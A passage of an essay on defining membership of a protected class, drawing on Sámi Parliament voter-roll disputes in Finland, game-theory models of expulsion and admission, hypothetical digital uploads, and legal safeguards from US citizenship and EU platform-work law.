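Tiina Sanila-Aikio, then President of the Sámi Parliament, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Another 25 Sámi brought a separate complaint. The committee found against Finland in both cases, adopting its views in November 2018 and publishing them on 1 February 2019.

The complainants' case was difficult because they still had their own votes. Article 1 of the covenant protects self-determination, but that right belongs to peoples, and the committee held that individuals cannot claim a breach of it. Instead, the committee used Article 1 to interpret two rights that individuals have.

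Article 25 gives citizens a right to take part in public affairs, and any conditions on voting must be objective and reasonable. The Finnish court had failed this test because it did not consistently require applicants to meet the Act's criteria and relied on their own opinions about who they were. Article 27 gives members of minorities the right to enjoy their culture together with the rest of their group. The committee reasoned that people can fully exercise this right only as a community, so a state that alters the community's political representation may harm every member, including those who can still vote. It concluded that the court had infringed the Sámi people's capacity to exercise "a key dimension of Sami self-determination in determining who is a Sami" (quoted in The Barents Observer's *UN Committee blasts Finland over electorate ruling for Sami Parliament*).

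This does not give a group unlimited power over its membership. The committee's chair, Yuval Shany, said that states may keep some oversight of Indigenous institutions if they use it carefully and on reasonable and objective criteria. Article 27 has also helped someone the law had excluded. *Views Adopted by the Committee Under Article 5(4) of the Optional Protocol* (2020) cites as a precedent *Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), in which a woman had lost her Indian status by marrying a man without it. The committee found that Canada had violated her rights by not allowing her to live on the reserve where she grew up.

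In June 2022 the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which monitors a different UN convention, also found against Finland, in the case brought by Nuorgam and others. It emphasised the complainants' right, as an Indigenous people, to decide collectively who makes up the Sámi Parliament.

Neither committee can enforce its findings. But after the Human Rights Committee issued its views, the Supreme Administrative Court changed its interpretation of section 3, according to the Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Reprimands to the Sámi Parliament and its Executive Board and legal secretary* (2026). The change did not cancel the court's earlier final rulings admitting people to the roll.

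### The removals and the repeat election

When the election board drew up the 2023 roll, it left off nearly 70 people who had final rulings in their favour, including Kari Kyrö, a sitting member of the Sámi Parliament. The board's members relied partly on the UN committees' recommendations.

On 27 March 2024 the Supreme Administrative Court ordered the board to restore these voters and repeat the election. The Sámi Parliament's *UN Human Rights Committee requests Finland to refrain from retaliation measures* (2024) gives their number as 65, while Eye on the Arctic's *Finnish Court annuls 2023 Sámi elections* (2024) gives 72. The new election ran from 3 June to 1 July 2024.

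The Sámi Parliament objected that Finnish law allowed the court to intervene only until the electoral process ended, which had happened the previous autumn. All seven members of its Executive Board complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which registered the complaint and asked Finland not to retaliate against them while the case was pending. By then the police suspected members of the election board and the previous Executive Board of a crime.

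In January 2026 Deputy-Ombudsman Maija Sakslin concluded that both boards had acted unlawfully by disregarding the rulings. She thought them less blameworthy because they had relied on international human rights bodies and the court had since changed its interpretation. She also asked the Ministry of Justice to consider studying how the state could protect the rights and culture of the Forest Sámi and Inari Sámi, two smaller groups.

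The boards faced a real conflict between a domestic court and a UN committee, but their solution was dangerous. If an election board may ignore final judgments, its opponents have no secure place on the roll, and the people who control a minority's membership can also narrow it. Kyrö opposed the changes to the Act that the Sámi Parliament wanted, although this does not show that the board excluded him for his opinions.

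### The reform of 2025

On 19 June 2025, Finland's parliament voted 150 to 27, with 22 members absent, to reform the Act, according to the Sámi Parliament's *The Parliament of Finland has passed the amendment*. Applicants must still consider themselves Sámi, but the ways to qualify for the roll have changed.

| | Act of 1995 | Reformed Act |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Sámi as first language of the applicant, a parent or a grandparent | The same, or of a great-grandparent |
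| Old records | Descent from a registered "Lapp" | No longer counts |
| Parentage | A parent who was or could have been a voter | A parent on the roll for an election in 2027 or later |
| Appeals | To the Supreme Administrative Court | To an independent board, then to the court if it grants leave |

Under the language criterion in the 1995 Act, an applicant could rely on her own first language or that of a parent or grandparent. Now one Sámi-speaking great-grandparent is also enough, which raises the number of ancestors she can rely on from six to 14. The Saami Council supported the reform as a whole but criticised this extension because it does not ensure a living connection to the culture.

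The language criterion will also matter less with time. Once somebody has been on the roll for an election in 2027 or later, her children qualify through her, and their children can qualify in the same way, however distant their last Sámi-speaking ancestor. This resembles the one-parent rule that Canadian senators want for Indian status.

The reform also removes some people from the electoral roll. The election board transfers existing voters to the new roll automatically, but only if they meet the new criteria. Those who were admitted under the Lapp criterion or through the court's overall consideration will lose their votes unless they qualify another way, and their children can no longer rely on a parent's place on an earlier roll. The Finnish Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee acknowledged that some voters may lose their rights, but left section 3 unchanged because the Sámi Parliament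 had approved it.

The Constitutional Law Committee (Grundlagsutskottet) tried to reduce the danger of wrongful exclusion by asking for flexibility about evidence. It said the board should consider church records and other documents as well as the 1962 census. Applicants need not provide complete evidence, only enough on a reasonable assessment, but a certificate written specially for the application is not sufficient by itself. The committee also stressed that the roll settles only who may vote for the Sámi Parliament, and it was worried that officials had sometimes treated a place on the roll as relevant to other decisions.

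The Sámi Parliament proposes the members of the new appeals board, and the government appoints them. Board members cannot be members or employees of the Sámi Parliament, or members of its election board, and they do not have to be on the electoral roll. The Constitutional Law Committee of Finland's Parliament required two changes before it would accept the bill as constitutional. Lawyers must make up at least half of the panel in every case, and the Supreme Administrative Court must grant leave to appeal on the same grounds as in other administrative cases, rather than on the much narrower grounds the government had proposed. The court therefore keeps more control over the roll than the Sámi Parliament had negotiated.

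The reformed Act, which came into force in 2025, requires the Sámi Parliament to report every year to Finland's parliament. *Kun tuki loppui, se näkyi heti meillä* (Uusitalo, 2026) describes the first such report, from June 2026. In it, the Sámi Parliament asked for a replacement for an adult education grant that many people had used to study Sámi languages before the government abolished it in 2024.

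People admitted by the court remain active in Sámi politics. In August 2026 Riihitammela was due to replace a member of the Sámi Parliament who had taken a job at the parliament (Katermaa 2026, *Anni Koivisto luopuu saamelaiskäräjien jäsenyydestään*). New applicants for the 2027 election had to apply by the end of September 2026, and the election board must complete the roll by 31 December. No one will know until then how many existing voters the new criteria exclude.

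### Why the reform took so long

The reform ended the Lapp criterion thirty years after the Act of 1995 and almost fourteen years after the court changed course in 2011. The first working group on a new Act began in 2012, but three successive governments tried and failed to pass one. Parliament ran out of time to pass the last of their bills in early 2023.

Outside review helped. The UN findings came before the court changed its interpretation, and they gave supporters of reform an argument that did not depend on sympathy for the Sámi, since Finland had signed the treaties. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee discussed both UN committees' findings in its report. But the Human Rights Committee told Finland in 2019 to review section 3, and more than six years later the old criteria were still in force.

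The reform may have passed because of party politics. In a press release, *Adlercreutz, Henriksson ja Biaudet paikalla Inarissa saamelaisten kansallispäivänä* (2026), the Swedish People's Party (RKP) claims that it made the reform a condition of joining the government in 2023, and that the Act would not otherwise have passed. The party has an interest in taking the credit, but it was in the government that got the Act passed. It mainly represents Finland's Swedish speakers, so the Sámi had help from another minority whose votes the government needed.

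The Human Rights Committee asked Finland to report on its progress within six months, but the reform came 76 months after the committee published its views. Humans could not count on so much time. In the earlier example of monthly doubling, there would be only 64 million uploads after six months, but they would outnumber humans after thirteen. The delay was bearable in Finland because the disputed voters were a small part of the roll. Humans would also need an outside body that the majority took seriously, and it is unclear who could provide one if digital minds formed a majority everywhere.

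The Sámi also depended on the majority's consent throughout. Finland's parliament set the new criteria, though members of the Sámi Parliament had approved the draft by 15 votes to 3 in 2022. Because of that approval, International IDEA's *Sámi Parliament welcomes long-awaited reforms* (2025) is close to the truth politically, but not legally, when it says that the Sámi Parliament sets the criteria.

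Finland gives some other groups more control over the laws that govern them. Its parliament cannot amend the autonomy law of Åland, a self-governing group of Swedish-speaking islands, unless Åland's legislature agrees. When it considers the law that governs the Lutheran Church, it can correct technical errors in the church's proposal but cannot change the content. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee noted that no such restriction applies to the Sámi Parliament Act. The constitution forbids changes that endanger the Sámi people's rights and cultural autonomy, but within that limit a later parliament could rewrite section 3 of the Act by an ordinary majority, even if every member of the Sámi Parliament objected.

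## Why one change of membership leads to the next

Finland's parliament decides who may vote for the Sámi Parliament. If a constitution instead let only the members of a protected class decide who belongs to it, each time they admitted or expelled somebody they would change who makes the next decision. Members would therefore have to consider both whether they liked a change and what further changes it might lead to.

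### How far members will go in expelling one another

Suppose the members of a class share a fixed fund equally, and any majority can expel the rest and divide up their shares. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, shows why the expulsions can stop long before only one member is left. People will not join a purge if they expect to be the victims of the next one. The economist Gordon Tullock, whom Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin quote, expected instead that a junta would shrink through gradual exclusion until only one man remained.

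In the model, nobody can make a binding promise, everybody foresees what the others will do, and members would rather keep a small share than leave. If everyone has one vote, we can find the stable sizes by starting with the smallest class.

A class of two is stable because one person is not a majority. A class of three is unstable because two members can expel the third and then have nothing to fear from each other. A class of four is stable because expelling one member takes the votes of the other three, who would then form an unstable class. Whoever expects to be expelled next votes no. Classes of five, six and seven are unstable because four members form a majority in each and can expel the rest, leaving a stable class of four. A class of eight is stable because a majority needs at least five votes, so an expulsion would leave five, six or seven members, which are all unstable sizes.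 The stable sizes are therefore 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

In a class of seven that shares a fund of 280 a year equally, each member gets 40. If four members expel the other three, each of the four gets 70, and they can all expect to stay. Five members could instead expel the other two, but each would get only 56, and four of the five would then expel the fifth.

The 2008 paper gives a different series, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, because it assumes that members are nearly but not exactly equal in power. In a class of two, the slightly stronger member can expel the weaker one. This makes a class of two unstable and a class of three stable, which in turn affects which larger sizes are stable.

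| Members | With exactly equal votes | With slightly unequal power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | stable | shrinks to 1 |
| 3 | shrinks to 2 | stable |
| 4 | stable | shrinks to 3 |
| 5 | shrinks to 4 | shrinks to 3 |
| 6 | shrinks to 4 | shrinks to 3 |
| 7 | shrinks to 4 | stable |
| 8 | stable | shrinks to 7 |

Laws usually give people equal votes, so the doubling series is the better guide to formal expulsions. But a class of seven loses three members under one assumption and none under the other, so constitution drafters would be unwise to rely on a restraint that depends on such small differences.

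The fear of being next must also be strong enough to deter members from expelling others. In the class of eight, each member gets 35. Suppose five could expel the other three, knowing that one of the five would be expelled next but not which one. Each would have a four-in-five chance of ending up with 70, an average of 56. Someone who cared only about money would take the gamble unless expulsion cost her more than 105 on top of her lost share. Under the model clause, she would also lose the protection of the ban on killing, which should deter most people.

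Often, however, everybody would know who would be excluded next. *Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts, 2015) studies clubs with a fixed order of seniority, including cooperatives whose members each earn less as the membership grows. The member in the middle of the order would most like to lose everyone junior to her. If eight humans stood in such an order, with marginal humans at the end, the four safest members would have no selfish reason to oppose a purge. The last three would depend on the fifth to see that she was next and refuse to join.

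#### How an outside majority could exploit this

A digital majority that needed the consent of most humans could buy it without spending its own money. In the class of seven, a law that removed three members would raise the income of the other four by 75 per cent, and all of the extra money would come from the three it removed.

The digital majority would need more effort to shrink a stable class. It could promise five members of a class of eight that it would block every expulsion after the first. If they believed the promise, they would lose their selfish reason to protect the other three. Guaranteeing some members' places can therefore make the expulsion of the others more likely. The digital majority could also remove one member another way, for example through a court ruling or a generous payment for leaving. The remaining seven would be an unstable class, and might then expel three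 more without further encouragement.

Billions of people could never coordinate as precisely as the doubling rule requires. Under that rule, a class of 8,589,934,592 is stable but would become unstable if it lost one member, a difference nobody would notice. The model is more realistic if humans vote in a few large groups, such as seven regions of equal size. It also leaves out affection, conscience and the courts, all of which would restrain some people.

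A higher voting threshold limits how many members a class can lose in one round. If expulsion needs more than two thirds of the members, the stable sizes are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and so on. A class of seven then loses two members instead of the three it would lose under simple majority voting. No class can lose as much as a third of its members at once, whereas under simple majority voting it can lose almost half.

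### When newcomers vote on the next newcomers

Admissions can also lead to results that most of the original members did not want. Suppose a class has 100 members, who decide on admissions by simple majority. Forty of them would admit both uploads and copies of uploads, 25 would admit uploads but not copies, and 35 would admit neither. The members vote 65 to 35 to admit uploads, and 50 uploads join, all of whom want to admit copies as well. The class then votes 90 to 60 to admit copies, although 60 of the original 100 members are against it. Twenty-one uploads would have been enough to give the supporters of copies a majority.

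The 25 members in the middle could have foreseen this. If they would rather admit nobody than admit both groups, they should vote against the uploads, who then lose by 60 to 40. That vote keeps out the copies, but also the uploads, whom 65 of the 100 members would have welcomed. A binding rule against admitting copies would have removed their reason to reject the uploads.

The same three economists generalised this problem in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In one of their examples, a ruling elite prefers a constitutional monarchy to absolute rule. But a constitutional monarchy would give power to the middle class, which would then introduce full democracy, the outcome the elite likes least. If the elite looks far enough ahead, it keeps absolute rule.

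Members may also delay admitting a candidate they like. *Voting for Voters*, by Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, models a society that lasts for a known number of periods. One member's vote is enough to admit a candidate, and nobody leaves. Suppose there are three periods and Ann is the only founder. She likes Ben, but Ben would admit two people she dislikes. She gains one point for each period with somebody she likes and loses one for each period with somebody she dislikes.

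If Ann admits Ben at once, she has three periods with him and two with each of the others, for a total of minus one. If she admits him in the second period, the total is zero. If she waits until the third, the total is plus one, because there are no elections left for Ben to vote in. A constitution has no final period, so Ann would have to keep Ben out permanently or admit him without giving him a vote on admissions, perhaps by creating a separate legal class.

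Barberà and colleagues also show that members sometimes have reason to vote for people they dislike. One reason is that they need the newcomer's vote. In the class of 100, the 40 members who want copies might support uploads to gain their votes, even if they cared nothing for uploads. An outside majority that wanted to dilute the class could exploit this by first proposing the uploads whom members liked most and who were most willing to admit others.

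#### Where growth stops, and how it starts again

A class can stay at a size that the deciding voter does not prefer, because she foresees where a change would lead. In an example from Roberts, with sizes added here, a club has 13 members and the voter in the middle would prefer 12. But a club of 12 would vote to shrink to 10, which she likes less than 13. She leaves the size alone as long as she gives the next period at least a quarter of the weight she gives the present one. Most voters would probably give it that much weight if votes were a year apart. If voters care almost nothing about the future, these stopping points disappear.

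Roberts also analyses clubs in which the voter in the middle always wants more members, for instance because members share the cost of something everyone can use. Suppose this voter always wants 100 more members than the club has and gives each period nine tenths of the weight of the one before, and that growth will stop at 1,000. Roberts's formula then takes a club of 800 to about 837 members, then 890, 990 and finally 1,000. The first steps are small because each electorate holds back, knowing that its successors will go further. Someone who saw 37 people join in the first round might not expect 100 to join in the third.

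The stopping point is also fragile. At 1,000 members, the voter in the middle still wants more members and refuses only because of what would follow. If an outside court then adds ten people, the members start to admit others, and the club grows towards the next stopping point instead of returning to 1,000.

These results assume that people can be ranked by the size of club they prefer, and that those who prefer a smaller club join first. Roberts gives the eastward expansion of the European Union as an example, because countries further east can be expected to want the Union to extend further east. A majority has to approve each step, whereas under the vouching rules described earlier a single member could open the class.

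### From an implant to a mind with no human original

Digital minds and hybrids would probably not all ask for membership at once. The table shows an order in which each case differs only a little from the one before. The second row describes a thought experiment, impossible today, in which surgeons replace neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job.

| Case | What is new | A reason to admit |
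|---|---|---|
| A member with a brain implant | A device does part of the brain's work | She is the same patient as before the operation |
| A member whose neurons surgeons gradually replace | Devices end up doing all of it | No single replacement makes a noticeable difference |
| An upload of a member | The mind starts running on a computer after a scan | He functions as the previous patient does |
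| Copies of the upload | There are several of him | Each remembers the same human life |
| Edited copies | They think or want different things | Human members also change their characters |
| A mind with no human original | Nobody was ever scanned | Its origin is not its fault |

This order fits Roberts's assumption fairly well. Somebody with an implant may expect to need a full replacement one day, and an upload who plans to copy himself has an interest in the legal status of the copies. So each group that joins would bring votes for admitting the next. A shared fund would give uploads who are already members a reason to oppose admitting copies, because they would lose part of their income. They might still vote to admit the copies out of a sense of justice or a wish to control a veto.

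#### The good-faith case for each step

The strongest case for a further change of membership is moral rather than strategic. It rests on two principles from *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* by Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014). The first, substrate non-discrimination, holds that the material of a mind matters no more to its moral status than skin colour does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore compare rejecting this principle to racism, and Bostrom and Shulman later defended it too. The second, ontogeny non-discrimination, holds that two beings with the same functioning and conscious experience have the same moral status even if they came to exist in different ways. Most people already accept this for humans, since they do not think a child conceived in a laboratory counts for less.

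Together, the principles support the steps from implant to copy, if we assume that the upload is conscious in the way the human was. They also cover a designed mind that functions and feels exactly as some human could. They do not directly cover edited copies, because an edit changes how a mind functions. To admit an edited copy, we must also assume that the particular change does not matter, which is easy to accept if the copy was edited to enjoy opera but much harder if it was edited to vote as its maker wishes.

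This gap matters because small differences can add up to a large one. If each case is equal to the next in everything that counts, the first is equal to the last, but if each is only similar to the next, the first and last may be very different. A legislator who accepts both principles can therefore admit unedited copies and still ask for a new argument before going further.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also deny that equal moral status requires identical laws. They use reproduction as an example. A society can afford to let people have as many children as they like while promising to support any child whose parents cannot, because humans take years to raise a child. Combining those policies would be ruinous for minds that could copy themselves very quickly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that familiar rules of this sort depend on facts about humans and must change when the facts do, even if the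 deeper moral principles stay the same.

One can therefore accept the moral argument for every row of the table and still refuse to extend every legal right. The reasons to forbid killing an upload are not automatically reasons to let it vote on how humans use the land.

#### Where a law could stop

The first replaced neuron does not differ in kind from the last, so a line between them would have to be a limit on artificial parts, and such a limit has the weaknesses described earlier.

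A law could instead exclude scanned uploads by requiring that a member's life has continued in one body without a break. A patient would meet that test if surgeons replaced his neurons over ten years, but an upload would not, and the person it was copied from might even still be alive. The requirement would be clear and would limit the number of members, but it would also exclude someone who was scanned on his deathbed because he could not wait ten years. His upload might function exactly as the surgical patient does, and would have good reason to call the distinction arbitrary.

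A better argument supports drawing a line between an upload and his copies. Two copies are not the same person, so they cannot both be the same person as the original. The law could recognise one continuation of each human and give the human and that continuation a single place in the class. If eight billion humans each made ten copies, the class would still have eight billion places, rather than the 88 billion it would have if the law also admitted every copy.

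Limiting each person to one place in the protected class would disadvantage that person's copies. They all remember the same life, and the law would have to choose one of them to hold the place or make them share it. If the ban on killing protected only the holder, the others could legally be killed because of a rule for counting members. The limit is therefore defensible for funds and votes, but only if the copies have some other protection against being killed.

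A line after edited copies would admit any mind descended from a human scan and no others. It would do almost nothing to prevent dilution, because a single scan could produce a trillion members, and editors could give all of them the same political opinions. It would also exclude a designed mind that resembled humans far more closely than some of the edited copies did, which is hard to defend under the ontogeny principle.

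Of these lines, the one between an upload and his copies offers the most protection relative to its drawbacks. It allows for the possibility that a person survives as an upload, and only prevents copying from multiplying that person's share and vote. But if the class has already admitted many copies, they could vote to abolish the line.

### Changes that nobody plans

A concept can also widen without any strategy or moral argument. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots fell from 50 per cent to 6 per cent during the session. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The shift occurred even when the researchers warned participants about it, or told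 them to be consistent and paid them for doing so.

The researchers found the same pattern in less visual judgments. Some participants judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was threatening. As threatening faces became rare, they began to find neutral faces threatening. Others reviewed 240 research proposals, and as unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the innocuous ones.

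Officials who decide case by case who counts as human might drift in a similar way. If ordinary humans fell from half of their cases to 6 per cent, the officials might start to see hybrids and uploads as human, even if the law hadn't changed. The same drift could narrow the class if officials were looking for people who lacked some mental capacity. Once they had removed the clearest cases, they might start to see milder impairments as severe.

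Later experiments show that the drift depends on the conditions. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, Lyu and colleagues (2021) told some participants after every answer whether it was right. With this feedback the effect reversed, and people became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue when blue dots were rare. In *Range-Frequency Effects Can Explain and Eliminate Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Levari (2022) traced the original result to a general habit of judging each item against the others in the series.

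Unlike people sorting dots, judges have precedents, give written reasons and hear lawyers argue about where the line should be. Precedents may anchor their judgments, but they are not the kind of feedback that Lyu and colleagues gave, because nobody can tell a judge the correct answer about an upload. A judge may also change her mind about uploads because living among them has given her good reasons to, which would not be an error. All the participants in the experiments were human, so the experiments may be weak evidence about digital judges.

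If the effect carries over to officials, it could begin long before humans are a minority. The participants responded to the mix of cases they were shown, and officials who handle only disputed claims see few ordinary humans even when they make up nearly all of the population.

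## Safeguards against narrowing

The most direct defence against a majority voting to expel members is to take that decision away from voters. Under a non-removal rule, nobody loses membership without their free consent, however large the majority against them. American citizenship law has had such a rule since 1967, and its history shows what the rule prevents and how governments can get round it.

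### A non-removal rule

Beys Afroyim was born in Poland and became an American citizen in 1926. He moved to Israel in 1950 and voted in an Israeli election the next year. A federal statute took citizenship away from anyone who voted in a foreign election, and in 1960 the State Department refused to renew his passport. The Supreme Court had upheld that statute in *Perez v. Brownell* (1958) as a proper use of Congress's power over foreign affairs.

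In *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967), the Supreme Court voted five to four to overrule *Perez v. Brownell* (1958). The majority held that Congress cannot take citizenship from a person who has not voluntarily renounced it. The justices relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which says that everyone born or naturalised in the United States and subject to its jurisdiction is a citizen. Congress had already granted citizenship to Black Americans by statute in 1866, but the amendment's sponsors feared that a later Congress could repeal it, so they put the definition into the Constitution.

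Justice John Harlan objected in his dissent that "voluntary" has two meanings. A person may intend to give up citizenship, or may freely do something that the law treats as giving it up. The second meaning would leave a large gap in a non-removal rule for humans. A legislature could declare that anyone who accepts a certain brain implant has renounced membership, and call the renunciation voluntary because the patient chose to have the operation.

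The Supreme Court's *Vance v. Terrazas* (1980) closed this gap. Laurence Terrazas, a citizen of the United States and Mexico from birth, applied for a certificate of Mexican nationality while studying in Monterrey. The form he signed included an oath of allegiance to Mexico and an express renunciation of American citizenship. The Court held that the government must prove he intended to give up his American citizenship, not just that he took the oath freely.

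But the same decision made that intention easier to prove. In 1958 the Court had required clear and convincing evidence that an American drafted into the Japanese army had served voluntarily. Congress responded in 1961 with a statute that required only a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that a claim is more likely true than not. The statute also presumed that people act voluntarily, so a citizen who claims duress has to prove it. In *Terrazas* the Court accepted both rules, over objections from Justices Thurgood Marshall and John Paul Stevens that taking away citizenship should require a higher standard of proof.

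The standard of proof can make a large difference. Suppose officials bring 1,000 cases, and in each one the evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that the person meant to renounce protected status. On a preponderance of the evidence, the government wins every case, and about 400 people lose a status they never intended to give up. If the law required 90 per cent certainty, the government would win none. A constitution that forbids removal without consent but lets an ordinary majority set the standard for proving consent therefore protects people much less than it seems to.

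*Afroyim* also left courts able to cancel naturalisations that were obtained unlawfully. In the digital case, an agency could use a similar exception by claiming to correct the records rather than remove anyone. It might say that a woman never met the definition of a human and was registered by mistake, much as Canadian officials registered two women under the Indian Act and took them off the register two years later. A non-removal rule can limit such corrections to cases where the member herself committed fraud, and set a deadline for bringing those cases. It should also treat a suspension, such as during a coma, as a removal.

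### People not yet born

A non-removal rule protects only people who are already members. President Trump's executive order of 20 January 2025 shows how a government can narrow a class without removing anyone from it. The order denied citizenship to children born in the United States if the mother's stay was unlawful or only temporary and the father was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. It applied only to children born more than thirty days after Trump signed it, so it took citizenship from nobody who already had it, and *Afroyim* alone could not have stopped it.

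The Fourteenth Amendment did stop the executive order, because it also contains a rule about birth. In *Trump v. Barbara*, decided by the Supreme Court on 30 June 2026, Chief Justice Roberts wrote for five justices that children born in the United States to parents present unlawfully or temporarily are citizens at birth. He traced the rule to English common law, under which a child born in Britain to a foreign woman remained a British subject even if they left the next day. The constitutional text supported the same conclusion, since the Citizenship Clause contains none of the order's words "mother", "father", "lawful" and "temporary".

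Six justices found the order unlawful, but only five on constitutional grounds. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought it violated an immigration statute that uses the same words as the Citizenship Clause. In his view Congress could amend that statute to create new exceptions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) explains. If one of the other five had agreed with him, the citizenship of these children would have depended on ordinary legislation.

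Opponents of birthright citizenship took up his suggestion at once. After the ruling, Trump wrote that "No long and unwieldy Constitutional Amendment is necessary", according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Blocking Trump Birthright Citizen Attack a 'Real Relief'*. In July Senator Jim Banks announced a bill that would define people who enter without authorisation, or in order to give birth, as "invaders", and deny citizenship to their children. The word matters because the common law made an exception for children born in places that an enemy had captured. The bill would keep the general rule but place a large group of people within this old, narrow exception.

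The majority's reasoning leaves little room for this. The exception existed because the sovereign had no control over captured territory, but American law governs people who cross the border without permission. Townhall's *This Republican Just Introduced a Bill to Enshrine Trump's Immigration Policy* (2026) predicts that the bill will struggle in the Senate, where two Republicans have argued that only a constitutional amendment could end birthright citizenship. To propose an amendment, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, and three quarters of the states must then ratify it.

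A clause that protects humans needs a birth rule, and that rule should define any exceptions instead of leaving them to a legislature. It could make every child of a member of the protected class a member too, whatever the child's genes and whether a woman or an artificial womb carried the pregnancy. That would block both a limit on inherited genetic edits and any cut-off like Canada's second-generation one.

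### Several ways to qualify

A law can also list several criteria and protect anyone who meets at least one. A child from an artificial womb might fail a test of birth from a human mother but pass a test of genetic descent, while a heavily edited child might pass the birth test but fail the genetic one. Under such a law, no single new technology or hostile ruling would exclude either child.

The same approach makes it easier to prove membership. In the earlier example, where 95 per cent of humans could supply each of three documents, about 1.1 billion could not supply all three. If any one document were enough, only one person in 8,000 would fail, or a million people. This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that lacking one document is unrelated to lacking another, and a fire at a registry can destroy every record a family has. In such cases, testimony from relatives or neighbours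 would help more than a fourth document from the same registry.

The weakness of alternative criteria is that a legislature can repeal them one at a time. The early repeals exclude few people, because almost everyone still meets another criterion. If there are three criteria, and 95 per cent of humans meet each of them independently of the others, the first repeal raises the share of humans excluded from about 0.01 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and the second raises it to 5 per cent.

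| Criteria left | Humans who meet none of them |
|---|---|
| Three | 1 million |
| Two | 20 million |
| One | 400 million |

Each repeal excludes about twenty times as many people as the law excluded before it. A population that accepted the first repeal as harmless would lose its best chance to stop the second. The list of criteria therefore needs to be entrenched as firmly as the protections, although a longer list also makes it easier for outsiders to qualify.

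### Presumptions, and the example of employment

If nobody can prove whether a person is a member, the result depends on who has to prove it. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews American immigration decisions, once heard the case of a woman who believed she had voted in Mexico in 1964, when Americans still lost their citizenship for doing so. A Mexican official searched the voting records and found no record of her. The government had the burden of proof, so she remained a citizen despite her own recollection.

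Employment law offers a larger test, because employers write the contracts and often save money by classifying workers as independent contractors, who usually have no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay. In 2004 Dynamex, a delivery company, reclassified its Californian drivers in this way. Drivers who sued said that they did essentially the same work as before. In 2018 the California Supreme Court used their case to adopt what lawyers call the ABC test for the state's wage rules. A worker is an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

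- A: the worker is free from the company's control in doing the work.
- B: the work is outside the company's usual business.
- C: the worker is customarily engaged in an independent business of the same kind.

The test combines a presumption with alternative criteria. It treats the worker as an employee unless the company proves all three points, so failing any one is enough. If a company has an 80 per cent chance of proving each point, and the chances are independent, it has about a 51 per cent chance of proving all three. Point B is particularly hard to prove for a company that sells rides, because it has to argue that its drivers are not part of its business.

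A state law, AB 5, extended the test to most of California's labour code from January 2020, with exemptions for doctors, lawyers and many others. Uber, Lyft and other app companies then spent about $200 million on a ballot measure, Proposition 22, which about 59 per cent of voters approved that November. It classifies app-based drivers as contractors if the company lets them choose their hours, refuse jobs and work for competitors. In return, the drivers received some benefits, including guaranteed minimum earnings for time spent on a job, but not for time spent waiting for one.

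Proposition 22 took app drivers as a group outside the presumption, so the companies did not have to rebut it for each driver. Most amendments need a seven-eighths vote in each house of the legislature, which makes the exception harder for legislators to change than the rule was, though voters could still repeal it by a simple majority. The California Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024. Few of the people who approved it drove for the apps, and a digital majority voting on an exception to the definition of "human" would similarly be deciding the legal status of others.

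#### What presumptions have changed

The evidence on AB 5 is mixed at best. Palagashvili, Suarez and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Assessing the Impact of Worker Reclassification* that self-employment in the affected occupations fell by 10.5 per cent and total employment by 4.4 per cent. They found no robust sign that companies had turned contractors into employees. The Mercatus Center, which published the study, generally favours lighter regulation, and the law took effect only weeks before the pandemic, which makes its effects hard to isolate. Still, a company that doesn't want employees can hire fewer people, while a state has no similar lawful way to avoid someone it must treat as human, so rules on who counts as human would probably not have this particular drawback.

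Spanish law has presumed since August 2021 that delivery riders who work under a platform's management are employees. Deliveroo, a large platform, left the country that year. Glovo, another large platform, kept using self-employed riders despite heavy fines, and announced only in December 2024 that it would employ them. The presumption changed how Glovo classified its riders, but this took more than three years and persistent enforcement by inspectors.

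The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires every member state to have a presumption of employment in national law by 2 December 2026. Spain, Portugal and Belgium had already adopted their own. The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed five signs that a platform controls its workers, any two of which would have triggered the presumption. The final text instead applies it when facts indicate control and direction under national law and practice, read in light of European case law. The platform must then prove that the worker is not an employee. For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only the period from that date.

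In 2021 the Commission forecast that its proposal would lead to between 1.7 and 4.1 million people being reclassified. The final directive could have a smaller effect, because a country can weaken the presumption by requiring strong evidence of control before applying it. A presumption of humanity would have the same weakness if it applied only to people who first showed "signs of human functioning". Basing it on something that a person in a coma also has, such as a living human body, would be much safer.

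### Protection during a dispute, and the right to sue

A presumption decides who wins when the evidence is unclear, but a person also needs protection while the case is being decided. In August 2020 a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees. An appeal court suspended the order while the companies challenged it. The court upheld the order in October, but voters approved Proposition 22 before it took effect, so the order never protected the drivers.

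The children in the birthright case fared much better. More than seventeen months passed between Trump's order and the final ruling, but lower courts blocked the order throughout. That protection nearly failed in June 2025, when the Supreme Court limited the power of single judges to block a policy nationwide (Dwyer and Hutzler, 2025, *Supreme Court, in birthright citizenship case, limits judges' power*). Parents in New Hampshire responded with a class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position, and a judge there blocked the order for all the children it would have affected. In a separate challenge, a pregnant woman whom Courthouse News calls Monica said she was suing for others too because "every pregnant mother cannot file a lawsuit".

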